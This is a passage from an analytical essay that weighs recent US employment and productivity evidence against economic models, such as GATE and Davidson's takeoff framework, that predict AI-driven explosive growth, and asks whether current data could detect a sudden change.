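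Bayesian Investor expects other weak links, such as energy, to remain after 2030. Conversable Economist notes that AI can't create land or natural resources, and that organisations and politics may be slow to adapt. The measured automation rate doesn't show how much these constraints would limit growth, because it covers only the tasks that pass from people to machines.

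## Employment data since the release of ChatGPT

Employment records are much more recent than Jones and Tonetti's series. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the mix of American jobs has changed at about its usual pace. But in one large set of payroll records, employment of people in their early twenties has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI.

### The mix of jobs

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, examined whether the mix of jobs has changed faster since ChatGPT's release than it did after earlier computer technologies were introduced. It used data from the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. According to Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds*, the Lab measured the change with a dissimilarity index, which is normally half of Deming and colleagues' churn measure.

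The Lab's October 2025 report covers the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release. It compares them with the birth of the personal computer in the 1980s and the early internet in the 1990s (Axios, *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI*, 2025). Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* says the job mix changed "marginally faster" after ChatGPT than in those periods. But Nolan's *The AI jobs apocalypse is not yet upon us* (2025) reports that most of the shifts were already under way in 2021. Declines in information, finance and professional services, which are highly exposed to AI, had also mostly begun before ChatGPT.

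The early start is good evidence that AI didn't start the faster change. It is weaker evidence that AI had no effect later, because the pandemic's disruption should have faded by 2025, and something else may have kept the pace up.

The Lab also sorted workers by how exposed their jobs are to AI. The shares of workers in high-, medium- and low-exposure jobs hardly changed, and the share of unemployed people who came from exposed jobs did not grow. The Lab acknowledges that its method could miss small, early effects but says it would detect large ones.

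The results were much the same a year later. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the Lab's update of 14 October 2026 found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment. It was still unclear whether the changes in the job mix had followed AI's arrival.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

Payroll records can be used to study smaller groups than a household survey allows. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million Americans. They followed a fixed set of firms month by month, sorted occupations into fifths by Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores, and compared age groups within each fifth.

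By September 2025, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen 16 per cent relative to the least exposed. This estimate adjusts for anything that affected all of a firm's staff equally, such as a bad year for the firm. Employment of older workers in the most exposed occupations grew 6 to 9 per cent.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues' August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine* extends the data to June 2026 and reports a shortfall of 19 per cent. The new figure is simpler. Since November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grown 10 per cent in the other three:

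shortfall = 1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 19 per cent

The rise from 16 to 19 per cent is partly due to a change of method. In July 2025, the shortfall was 15 per cent on the simple measure and 13 per cent on the adjusted one. The shortfall on the simple measure has still grown by about four percentage points in a year. The drawback of this measure is that it does not adjust for how individual firms are doing. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues explain that the adjusted estimates became more sensitive to modelling choices after the researchers improved their data.

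The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now updates the figures monthly. The table shows yearly employment growth from ChatGPT's release to spring 2026.

| Age group | Least exposed fifth of occupations | Most exposed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| All ages | +2.0% | +1.1% |
| 22 to 25 | +2.0% | −3.8% |

Firms reduced the number of young workers in exposed jobs by hiring fewer rather than dismissing more. Those already in these jobs became less likely to leave or lose them. Base pay hardly differed between more and less exposed jobs, though the records omit bonuses and shares.

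The best evidence that AI played a part comes from data on how people use it. Anthropic classifies conversations with its Claude models by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth since 2022 was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations where handing over tasks was one standard deviation more common. This difference shrinks steadily with age. Working with the model had no such association with job losses.

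### Interest rates and timing

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), two economists at Google, think the Federal Reserve's interest rate rises are a more likely cause than AI. In *Looking for the Ladder*, they point out that job advertisements for the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release and just as the Fed began its steepest series of rate rises in forty years. About 38 per cent of workers in the most exposed fifth are in information, finance and professional services, which they consider especially sensitive to borrowing costs.

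They also find the speed of the decline implausible. Nearly half of the fall in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. Businesses could build their own applications on ChatGPT's technology only from March of that year, and OpenAI did not release a version with privacy guarantees for companies until August.

Their explanation for why the young suffered most is that a hiring freeze shrinks only the youngest age group. In an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, a year without hiring or dismissals would shrink the 22–25 group by a quarter, because the 25-year-olds would turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds would arrive. Every older group would stay the same size because younger colleagues would age into it.

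Any cut in hiring would appear first among the youngest workers, whether AI or interest rates caused it, so stable employment among older workers does not by itself show that experience protects them from AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that they find a similar gap between exposed and unexposed jobs among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree, where the two kinds of job depend on new hires to a more similar extent.

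Their first reply on interest rates is that the occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure. Adjusting for this sensitivity leaves the gap between the most and least exposed fifths at 18 per cent. The adjustment may be inadequate because the sensitivity ratings come from interest rate changes before 2020, which mainly affected goods-producing industries. A better reply is that the gap kept widening through mid-2026, long after rates had peaked.

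Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) partly concede the point about timing in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. They report that the decline becomes notable only in 2024 once they adjust for changes within each firm, and they accept that other causes explain at least part of the earlier fall. This removes much of the objection about speed, but it also means that the headline figure, which counts from November 2022, includes some losses that AI probably didn't cause.

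The pandemic is another possible cause. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, then fell back to its 2018–2019 level by November 2022. The fall of 17 or 18 points since then is therefore more than a reversal of the earlier rise.

Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap halves to 9 points and is only borderline significant. Something other than AI, such as lost schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates, or AI may be hurting them because it is good at what universities teach. The data can't separate these explanations well because graduates make up no more than 35 per cent of workers in any of the least exposed occupations.

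The gap also does not appear clearly in national data. From 2022 to 2024 it was 13 points in the payroll sample but 2 points in the American Community Survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in exposed jobs. Recent revisions to the survey's population weights explain some of the difference between the sources. The payroll sample also overrepresents large firms, so applying its 19 per cent figure to the whole country would be a mistake.

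### Measures based on actual use

A gap between exposed and unexposed jobs may have little to do with actual AI use. In March 2026 Anthropic tried to address this with a measure that combines exposure scores with records of Claude use. According to a summary of the results by Digital Applied (2026), the difference in unemployment between exposed and unexposed workers was small and statistically insignificant. Workers aged 22 to 25 were 14 per cent less likely than before to find jobs in exposed occupations, but the drop was only marginally significant.

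The two findings are compatible and fit the payroll records, in which firms hired less without dismissing more. Unemployment by occupation is also a poor measure of how beginners are faring, because the official survey classifies unemployed people by their last job. A graduate who has never had a job isn't counted under any occupation.

Studies comparing firms have produced conflicting results on whether AI reduced junior employment. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at American firms that adopted AI, compared with firms that didn't. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found the same pattern by age, but it was unrelated to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. This seriously challenges the idea that AI caused the decline, at least there. Neither comparison isolates the effect of AI, because firms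 that take it up may differ from others in many ways.

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) also uses records of Claude use and finds no effect on employment. It reports that real wage growth fell by 6.7 per cent in high-use occupations after 2023. The largest effects were among service workers and the lowest paid, which is unexpected because people use the software mostly for office work.

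Evidence on new graduates is similarly mixed. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that for graduates in the most exposed subjects, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 per cent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) finds no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even after counting people who want a job but aren't looking for one. These findings can both be right, because Fairlie and Wu's main figures cover graduates in all subjects, and because a programming graduate who takes a job in a shop earns less but isn't unemployed.

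### A small group in a large total

Total employment in the payroll sample rose 6 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026. A steep fall among young workers in exposed jobs hardly affects that figure:

1. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4 per cent of the sample, and 57 per cent of them were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. That is about 4.2 per cent of all workers.
2. This group shrank by 11 per cent, which took about 0.5 points off the growth of the total.
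3. If it had grown by 10 per cent, like its less exposed peers, total employment would have risen by 6.9 per cent instead of 6.

Yale's finding of near-normal change doesn't conflict with the payroll study's finding of a large gap. Even if the payroll sample were typical of the country, the missing jobs would move the dissimilarity index by less than one point over three and a half years.

If AI caused the whole shortfall, a rough estimate is that machines replaced about 0.9 per cent of jobs in 43 months, or about 0.25 per cent a year. That is below both the 0.7 per cent a year that Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate for displacement since 1987 and Jones and Tonetti's 1.7 per cent of tasks a year. At the 23 per cent a year that a rapid takeoff would need, machines would have taken over more than half of the remaining human tasks in the same 43 months.

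The comparison is weak because machines can take over much of a job's work without eliminating the job. The employment shortfall among young workers captures only automation that led firms to hire fewer people, so the true pace of automation could be several times higher. It could also be lower if interest rates or education explain much of the shortfall.

Total employment can remain stable even as machines take over many tasks, because displaced workers can find other jobs, as farm workers did. The stable total does show that AI has not so far destroyed jobs faster than the economy creates them. The change in employment among young workers is a more useful early sign of where firms are starting to need fewer people.

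### Productivity so far

If machines were taking over work much faster than before, output per hour should eventually grow faster too. Its growth has picked up somewhat. *Understanding AI and Productivity* (Syverson, 2026) puts US labour productivity growth at about 1.5 per cent a year in the 2010s. Jason Furman, a former chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, calculates an average of 2.1 per cent since the end of 2019, according to *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* ("Has AI really raised productivity?") (Feng, 2026).

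Furman thinks AI may have contributed about half a percentage point in total over that period, roughly an eighth of the improvement on the 2010s. Spread over the years since ChatGPT's release, that is about 0.14 points a year, twice Acemoglu's forecast and a fifth of Aghion and Bunel's.

Most of the recent improvement in productivity probably has causes other than AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, concludes that AI has had only a small effect on productivity so far and that the recent pickup reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that the boom disappears after adjusting for hours worked or for how intensively firms use their existing staff and equipment.

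Total factor productivity supports an AI effect less than output per hour does. Fortune (2026) reports that total factor productivity has barely grown since a surge after the pandemic. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Feng that it was falling on the 2026 figures. These figures don't rule out an AI effect, because labour productivity also sped up before total factor productivity in the internet boom of the 1990s.

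Some economists believe AI has already begun to raise productivity. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the view that productivity growth doubled in 2025 as firms moved along a "J-curve", in which a new technology lowers measured productivity while firms learn to use it and raises it later. One strong year is weak evidence for this theory, since productivity figures are volatile and statisticians often revise them.

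AI's effect on spending is much easier to see. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, November 2026) reports that investment in data centres and their equipment has reached about 2.5 per cent of GDP, or $840 billion a year. Using the Federal Reserve's main economic model, Furman estimates that the building boom has raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent, because the United States imports most of the equipment. Including the accompanying rise in share prices brings the effect to 0.6 per cent. These are increases in the level of GDP since mid-2024, not in its yearly growth rate, and they come from people and firms buying more, not from machines taking over work. Furman calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large".

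The AI spending boom also makes the employment figures harder to interpret, because the jobs it created could have hidden some of the job losses from AI software. In Furman's simulation, the boom in data centres and share prices lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

Furman expects AI to deliver more than it has so far. He estimates that perhaps a tenth of firms have learned to get large gains from it, while most have yet to use it on any significant scale and some have become less productive as their staff experiment. He forecasts that labour productivity growth will rise to about 2.5 per cent a year, below both the 10 per cent that some people in Silicon Valley imagine and the roughly 3 per cent a year of 1995 to 2004, when the internet spread.

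## Growth models that predict a rapid takeoff

Published forecasts of how much AI will add to yearly growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario assumes that automation continues at its past pace, but the models that predict a rapid takeoff barely use that pace. In these models, the share of tasks AI can do depends on how much computing power its developers have, so that share can rise as fast as developers can buy chips and improve software.

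GATE, from the research institute Epoch AI, is one of the most detailed of these models. The paper *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) sets out its equations.

### Computing power instead of years

The model measures AI's resources in *effective compute*, the number of arithmetic operations multiplied by the quality of the software. If a better algorithm halves the operations needed for the same result, effective compute doubles. The studies cited in the paper find that algorithms improve this much every 8 to 16 months.

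Automation depends on the effective compute that developers have put into their largest AI system. The largest in early 2025 had taken about 5 × 10^25 operations. With the default settings, AI can do 10 per cent of tasks until this figure reaches about 10^30.6, and all of them at 10^36.5. In between:

share of tasks AI can do = 10% + 90% × (powers of ten above 10^30.6) / 5.9

Each tenfold increase in effective compute therefore adds about 15 percentage points. Running a trained system for longer on each problem can make up for a shortfall of up to 2.5 orders of magnitude in effective compute.

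If effective compute grows by a factor of about 3.2 a year, roughly the trend the paper assumes, new automation begins around 2030 and finishes in the early 2040s. The table shows the automation rate, x, that this timeline implies if firms use AI for every task it can do.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Automation rate (x) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 8% a year |
| 50% | 15% a year |
| 80% | 38% a year |
| 90% | 76% a year |

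The rate climbs because a constant yearly gain of 7.6 points is a growing fraction of the tasks people still do. Jones and Tonetti found instead that the yearly gain shrank and the rate stayed near 1.7 per cent.

GATE's formula resembles Hanson's theory of slow displacement, in which each tenfold increase in machine ability also automates an equal share of jobs. Hanson's version predicts slow automation because it spreads jobs over a very wide range of ability. GATE puts 90% of all tasks within six powers of ten, and nothing in the historical record confirms or refutes that width.

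Past automation enters the model only through the 10 per cent starting share. That figure is based partly on Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate that workers lost a net 10 per cent of task content between 1987 and 2017, and partly on the small share of world income that goes to computing. A starting share of 5 or 20 per cent would give much the same later path.

### From investment to output and back

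The model runs in a loop:

1. **Investment becomes compute.** A dollar spent on chips in 2025 buys about 10^18 operations a year. Rapid expansion costs disproportionately more, because a chip factory takes about two years to build, and 30 per cent of the stock wears out each year. Research improves chips and software, but each gain is harder than the last, and both have a ceiling.
2. **Compute becomes automation.** Training a larger system raises the share of tasks that AI can do. The remaining compute runs "digital workers" on those tasks. A digital worker needs 10^15 operations a year for the easiest task and 10^24 for the hardest. The compute available for running AI in 2025, about 10^28 operations a year, could supply ten trillion workers for the easiest task but only ten thousand for the hardest.
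3. **Automation becomes output.** Digital and human workers together supply the economy's labour, and people move to the tasks that AI can't do. All tasks are essential, with σ at about 0.6. Labour then combines with ordinary capital, such as buildings and machinery, to produce output.
4. **Output becomes investment.** An imaginary planner divides output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips and research, so as to give households the best consumption over time. The planner knows in advance how much compute full automation will take.

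Technology outside AI stands still, which makes the model too cautious in one respect. All the growth comes from adding capital and digital workers.

### 20 per cent growth at 30 per cent automation

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that under the model's default settings, world growth may exceed 20 per cent a year once AI can do 30 per cent of tasks, and 30 per cent a year once it can do 50 to 70 per cent. They had expected the remaining human tasks to slow growth more.

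A short calculation explains most of the result. Suppose AI goes from doing 10 per cent of tasks to doing 30 per cent, with as many digital workers as anyone could use. People then concentrate on 70 per cent of tasks instead of 90:

gain in effective labour = (0.9 / 0.7)^(1 / (1 − σ)) ≈ 1.9

Labour accounts for 65 per cent of production, so output rises by a factor of 1.9^0.65, or about 50 per cent, before the economy adds any ordinary capital. If this takes two years, growth is 23 per cent a year. At the historical automation rate of 1.7 per cent, the same change would take 15 years and add less than 3 per cent a year. The model's explosive growth therefore comes mainly from the speed of automation, which results from the assumed link between compute and tasks. Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3 would lower the gain from 50 per cent to 26 per cent, which affects growth less than stretching the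 change from two years to 15.

Potlogea and Ho also added three frictions to slow growth in the model. They cut the returns to research, had investors assume a 50 per cent chance that AI would never do more than 30 per cent of tasks, and stopped displaced workers from changing tasks. With all three frictions, growth is 12 per cent a year when AI can do 40 per cent of tasks, and it still becomes explosive around full automation. However, none of the frictions changes how much compute full automation takes.

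The default forecast for 2027 is growth of 23 per cent, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. Such fast growth comes so early mainly because the model's planner invests so much. The planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, more than a hundred times the $200 billion that the model uses for actual spending on computing hardware. Even the American data-centre boom of 2026, at $840 billion a year, is about a thirtieth of the planner's spending.

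The spending is rational in the model because full automation would capture much of the roughly $50 trillion that the world's workers earn each year. Potlogea and Ho take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. It is at least as good a reason to think that the model overstates the returns. Even when the model includes research frictions and investor uncertainty, the planner still invests about 15 per cent of world output, so those two factors don't fully explain the gap. A more likely explanation is that investors doubt the model's assumption that a program without a body can do any job.

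Epoch AI describes the outputs as conditional forecasts, not as its own view of the future, and its *Impact report 2025* lists calibration with real-world data as work still to do. Its announcement of *GATE* (2025) gives a looser range, with growth at 2 to 20 times the usual 3 per cent during the period of automation. The bottom of that range, 6 per cent, would be extraordinary for the world economy but not explosive.

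### Davidson's three-year takeoff

The model's link between compute and tasks comes largely from an earlier study, Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Davidson defines takeoff as the time between the point when AI could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and the point when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from the switch and could make it within a year if they prioritised it. AI at the starting point could add about $10 trillion a year to world output.

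This is closer to exposure than to the automated share, β, because a task counts whether or not anyone has automated it. Cognitive tasks also include the thinking parts of physical jobs, such as a plumber working out where a leak is.

Davidson's best guess is that the second point takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first, though anything from 10 to 100 million times seems plausible to him. He then estimates how long developers would need to cross this gap:

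- At an average of half a power of ten a year, four powers of ten take 8 years.
- A more careful model of investment, still without any help from AI, gives 12 years.
- If AI also speeds up research and the wider economy as it improves, takeoff shortens to 5 years.
- Running the model many times with different inputs gives a median of about 3 years.

The help from AI matters most, since it more than halves the estimate. The last step shortens it partly because AI may automate research on software and chips more easily than other work, and partly because full automation may need less compute than the best guess. The spread of results is wide:

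| Chance that takeoff is shorter | Simulation | Davidson's own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 years | 0.3 years |
| 50% | 2.9 years | 3 years |
| 90% | 12.5 years | 20 years |

Davidson's own estimates cover a wider range than the simulation's because the simulation leaves out sudden breakthroughs and delays in training and deploying AI. Even in his 20-year case, where AI goes from being able to do 20 per cent of tasks to 95 per cent, x would average about 14 per cent a year, eight times the past rate, if firms automated tasks as quickly as AI became able to do them.

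### When AI does the research

Davidson has since worked with several co-authors on the feedback from AI to AI research. In its simplest form, the question is whether software improves faster or slower as it gets better. With returns to research that GATE takes from studies of software such as chess programs:

growth rate of software quality = constant × researchers^0.4 / software quality^0.32

If AI does all the research, doubling software quality doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.4. It also makes further progress harder, which divides the growth rate by 2^0.32. The first effect is slightly larger, so each doubling comes about 6 per cent faster than the one before. If the first exponent were 0.3 instead of 0.4, each doubling would take longer than the one before, and growth would not keep accelerating.

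An advantage of 6 per cent builds up slowly, so a sudden explosion would need a large initial jump in research effort when AI replaces human researchers. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, include that jump in their model, along with the returns to research and the distance to physical limits. They estimate a 60 per cent chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year.

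Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* considers three feedback loops and puts the chance that each could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. The two chip loops need factories and equipment, so they should be slower to start.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines research in several sectors with a feedback loop in which higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the combined feedback outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation where AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, growth becomes infinite within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough, a point sceptics dispute.

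According to Trammell and Korinek's review, automating all production would raise growth dramatically even if people still did the research, but automating research alone might not.

### Returns to scale

Erdil and Besiroglu argue that AI could remove the main reason growth stays steady. An economy can use its output to build more machines but not more workers, so each extra machine adds less than the one before. If AI can replace labour, the economy can use its output to add labour as well as machines.

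Suppose output is proportional to ideas × capital^0.35 × labour^0.65:

1. Doubling capital alone multiplies output by 2^0.35, or 1.27.
2. Doubling capital and labour, now including digital workers, doubles output.
3. An economy of twice the size can also pay for twice as much research. In Jones and Tonetti's equation for ideas, that eventually raises the stock of ideas by about a quarter. Output is then 2.5 times as large.

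Doubling the inputs multiplies output by 2.5, so the economy's next doubling of inputs takes four fifths as long. The table shows this process from two starting speeds, without accounting for wear on machines or delays in research.

| Doubling of inputs | Slow start: years taken | Growth per year | Fast start: years taken | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 46 | 2.0% | 5.0 | 20% |
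| Second | 37 | 2.5% | 4.0 | 26% |
| Third | 30 | 3.1% | 3.2 | 33% |
| Fourth | 24 | 3.9% | 2.6 | 43% |

Both economies eventually grow explosively, but the slow one takes more than two centuries to reach growth of 30 per cent a year, while the fast one takes nine years. Increasing returns explain why growth would speed up, but a rapid takeoff also requires that the economy be able to add digital workers quickly from the start. Potlogea and Ho note that if it can add them fast enough, growth could be explosive even without increasing returns.

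How quickly digital workers can be added depends on their price. By GATE's figures, a digital worker for the hardest task needs about $1 million of 2025 chips, which lose $300,000 of their value a year. The average worker in the world earns about $14,000 a year. Effective compute per dollar would have to rise more than twentyfold before the digital worker cost less than the human one. At the model's starting rates of progress in chips and software, that would take about four years. The price of computing would therefore not delay automation much, provided that the estimate for the hardest task is right and the job needs no robot.

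### The Industrial Revolution as a precedent

Erdil and Besiroglu compare the possible effect of AI with that of the Industrial Revolution, when machines began to replace human and animal muscle and growth eventually rose about tenfold. Another tenfold rise would take the world from growth of 2 or 3 per cent a year to explosive growth. The precedent does show that the growth rate can change substantially.

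The Industrial Revolution gives less support to the idea of a rapid change. Economic historians generally put British growth in income per person below 1 per cent a year until about 1830, decades after the first cotton mills opened. The rise to 2 per cent took several generations and spread slowly to other countries.

It is also unclear whether replacing labour raised growth during the Industrial Revolution. Tractors, electric motors and computers replaced a great deal of labour after 1870, but American growth stayed at about 2 per cent. Proponents of takeoff can answer that these machines are a poor guide to AI because they replaced people only in some tasks, while AI could replace them in all. But that objection also applies to the Industrial Revolution, since early steam engines and spinning machines replaced people only in some tasks too.

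The returns-to-scale argument fits better with a longer span of history. Michael Kremer's 1993 study of population since one million BC, which Erdil and Besiroglu cite, describes a world in which labour could accumulate. More food allowed more people to survive, more people had more ideas, and those ideas increased food production. This feedback sped up population growth for most of history. It ended when richer families began to have fewer children, so that extra output no longer produced extra workers, but digital workers would restore it.

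This precedent has the right mechanism, but the evidence for it is weak. Ben Garfinkel, whose essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* they also cite, doubts that estimates of ancient populations are accurate enough to show a steady acceleration. Each cycle of the old feedback loop also took a generation, so it can't show how fast an economy could add workers if they were made in factories.

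### Clancy's objection and the missing robots

Tamay Besiroglu argued for explosive growth against the economist Matt Clancy in *The Great Inflection?*, a debate in Asterisk Magazine. Clancy's comparison of ten years of 20 per cent growth with ninety years at 2 per cent helps show what the models imply, since output would grow about sixfold in either case. Some of that growth could be in software and entertainment, but people would also want better homes, transport and medical care, which workers or machines would have to build and deliver within the decade.

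GATE avoids this difficulty by assuming that digital workers can do physical jobs without bodies. The paper acknowledges that the distinction between cognitive and manual tasks is likely to matter a great deal, but omits it because there are no good measurements of robot costs or the value of physical tasks. That is a fair reason to simplify a model, but the simplification removes the weak link that Jones and Tonetti consider most important. Proponents can reply that cheap digital engineers would design better robots and that the prospect of enormous profits would attract the money to build factories. That could well happen, though the factories would still take years to build.

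Potlogea and Ho partly share Clancy's distrust of growth models applied this far outside ordinary experience. They think anyone who puts the chance of 30 per cent growth this century below 1 per cent or above 99 per cent is badly calibrated.

### Lags, laws and land

Slow adoption would prevent explosive growth only if firms adopted AI at widely different times. If every firm adopted it five years late, the takeoff would come five years late and be just as steep. If some firms adopted it immediately and others took twenty years, the 50 per cent gain from raising the automated share of tasks from 10 to 30 per cent would add only about 2 per cent a year. Tractors and electric motors spread unevenly like this. If AI does too, the models' growth figures are too high even if their assumptions about what AI can do are correct.

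Regulation could permanently reserve some tasks for people. GATE mentions lawyers and judges as an example but doesn't model such limits. Suppose the law reserves 5 per cent of tasks for people, digital workers are unlimited in the rest, and displaced workers stay idle. Effective labour would then rise about a hundredfold at GATE's σ of 0.6, but only 3.6-fold at Jones and Tonetti's 0.3. GATE takes its σ from studies of capital and labour, which probably give too high a figure, so such laws may hold back growth more than a σ of 0.6 implies.

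Proponents reply that a country that blocked automation would fall behind its rivals, and that gains of tens of trillions of dollars a year are a strong reason to change the law. This argument is more convincing for accountancy than for courts. Limiting the size of training runs would be more effective than protecting occupations one by one, because in these growth models automating new tasks requires more compute. The limit would probably have to cover every country with enough chips for large training runs.

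Limits on land and natural resources are a harder objection to answer. The model's default settings give these inputs no share of production. If they accounted for 30 per cent, the most that the model allows, doubling everything else and raising ideas by a quarter would multiply output by 2^0.7 × 1.25, or 2.03, so returns would still be increasing, but only just. This formula assumes that the economy can keep using less land per unit of output. If it can't, resources would take a growing share of costs and growth would eventually slow.

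Heat is a more distant limit. The model caps computing at 2 × 10^38 operations a year, which is what the best possible chips of today's type could perform if powered by 1 per cent of the sunlight reaching Earth. That is about twenty billion times the compute available for running AI in 2025, so the cap would not prevent the early stages of a takeoff.

### How much compute does full automation take?

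The estimate of 10^36.5 operations comes from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who based it on comparisons with the human brain and with evolution. GATE allows values from 10^33 to 10^41. At a growth rate of half a power of ten a year, the ends of that range are 16 years apart, and neither is necessarily right.

The case for using compute to predict automation is stronger than the case for any particular number. In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that computer vision had 1.6 million times less processing power than the human visual system. At the pace of progress in chips, closing that gap would take until about 2016, roughly when image recognition became impressive. Researchers have since found that language models improve predictably with the compute used to train them, but mostly on statistical scores, such as how well they predict the next word. No comparable study connects compute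 to the share of paid work that AI can take over, and the straight line between 10 and 100 per cent was chosen for simplicity.

Compute may also run into engineering limits first. The GATE paper cites an estimate by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph that delays in moving data between chips could severely restrict training beyond 10^28 to 10^31 operations. Even if better software and longer computation on each problem help as much as the model's default settings allow, full automation would take a training run of about 10^30 actual operations, which is within that range. New chip designs or training methods might move the limit.

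Better algorithms could also make the effective compute scale misleading. Some let AI do the same tasks with less compute, while others let it do tasks that no amount of compute made possible before. Effective compute counts both as the same kind of progress. Efficiency gains could therefore raise it for years while AI became able to do few new tasks, and a single discovery of the other kind could make many new tasks possible at once.

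## Whether these measures could detect a sudden change

Most of the data series that economists use to measure automation end before 2024, and some have only one reading per decade. People who expect a rapid takeoff object that such data would not show a sudden change until long after it had begun, and they are largely right. For the same reason, the data can't support the claim that such a change is already under way.

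### Three years after a break

Suppose the automation rate changed just after Jones and Tonetti's last reading, in 2023, when machines did 81 per cent of tasks. After t years, the automated share would be:

β = 100% − 19% × e^(−x × t)

The table shows the result for 2026 at three rates. The last column gives the difference from the past trend as a number of tasks on a 120-task list, since Jones and Tonetti's lists have 100 to 150 tasks.

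| Automation rate from 2023 | Automated share in 2026 | Difference from past trend | Extra tasks automated, out of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% a year, as in the past | 81.9% | – | – |
| 4% a year, about as in computer manufacturing | 83.1% | 1.2 points | 1 or 2 |
| 20% a year, close to a rapid takeoff | 89.6% | 7.6 points | 9 |

An automation rate of 4 per cent a year would be more than twice the historical rate, but it would add only one or two tasks to the count. The language model that labels the tasks could easily get that many wrong. If somebody checked in time, nine tasks would be hard to miss.

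One reading per decade is too infrequent to detect a sudden change. The readings for car-making run from 1957 to 2017, so the next is due in 2027. If the industry automated at its usual 2.4 per cent a year until 2026 and then jumped to 20 per cent, the average for the decade would be 4.2 per cent, which matches computer manufacturing's long-run rate and would not reveal the jump. Economists could repeat the exercise every year at little cost, but the language model can only draw on what people have already written about an industry, and studies of ordinary firms appear with a delay.

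O*NET has a similar delay. It gets new answers for only about 100 of 880 occupations a year, so a half-point jump in every job's automation rating would raise the published average by only 0.06 points in the first year, half the size of the decline Sampson found. Researchers could avoid much of this delay by comparing only the newly surveyed occupations with their own earlier ratings. The sampling error is roughly a quarter of a point for one occupation but less than 0.03 points for the average of 100, so a half-point jump would be obvious in the first release. An increase in automation would still go undetected if workers didn't think of the new software as automation.

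Churn indices detect automation only when it changes the mix of jobs. The Yale tracker, which uses a monthly survey, could detect such a change quickly enough.

### How much a quiet series should count

Someone who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a takeoff has begun should ask how likely a given series would be to look normal if it had. Suppose the answer is 90 per cent, and that the series always looks normal when there is no takeoff. A normal reading then barely changes the estimate:

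0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 18 per cent

If a takeoff would leave the series looking normal only 30 per cent of the time, the estimate falls to 7 per cent. Task labels that end in 2023 belong with the first case.

Forecasters who expect a rapid takeoff and dismiss labour-market data as too slow to detect it also face a limit. They must base their confidence on other evidence, which in practice means tests of what AI can do. They are then assuming, without confirmation from labour-market data, that those test results will translate into economic change.

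### How proponents answer

Some proponents say that the break has happened but has not yet reached the data. This is reasonable for a series that ends in 2023, but it becomes less convincing with each year that passes without a break in the data. The claim is testable only if it comes with a date, as the forecast of general-purpose robots by about 2030 does. Hanson's argument that revolutions have precursors also weakens the claim somewhat, although proponents can cite AI's test results as the precursors.

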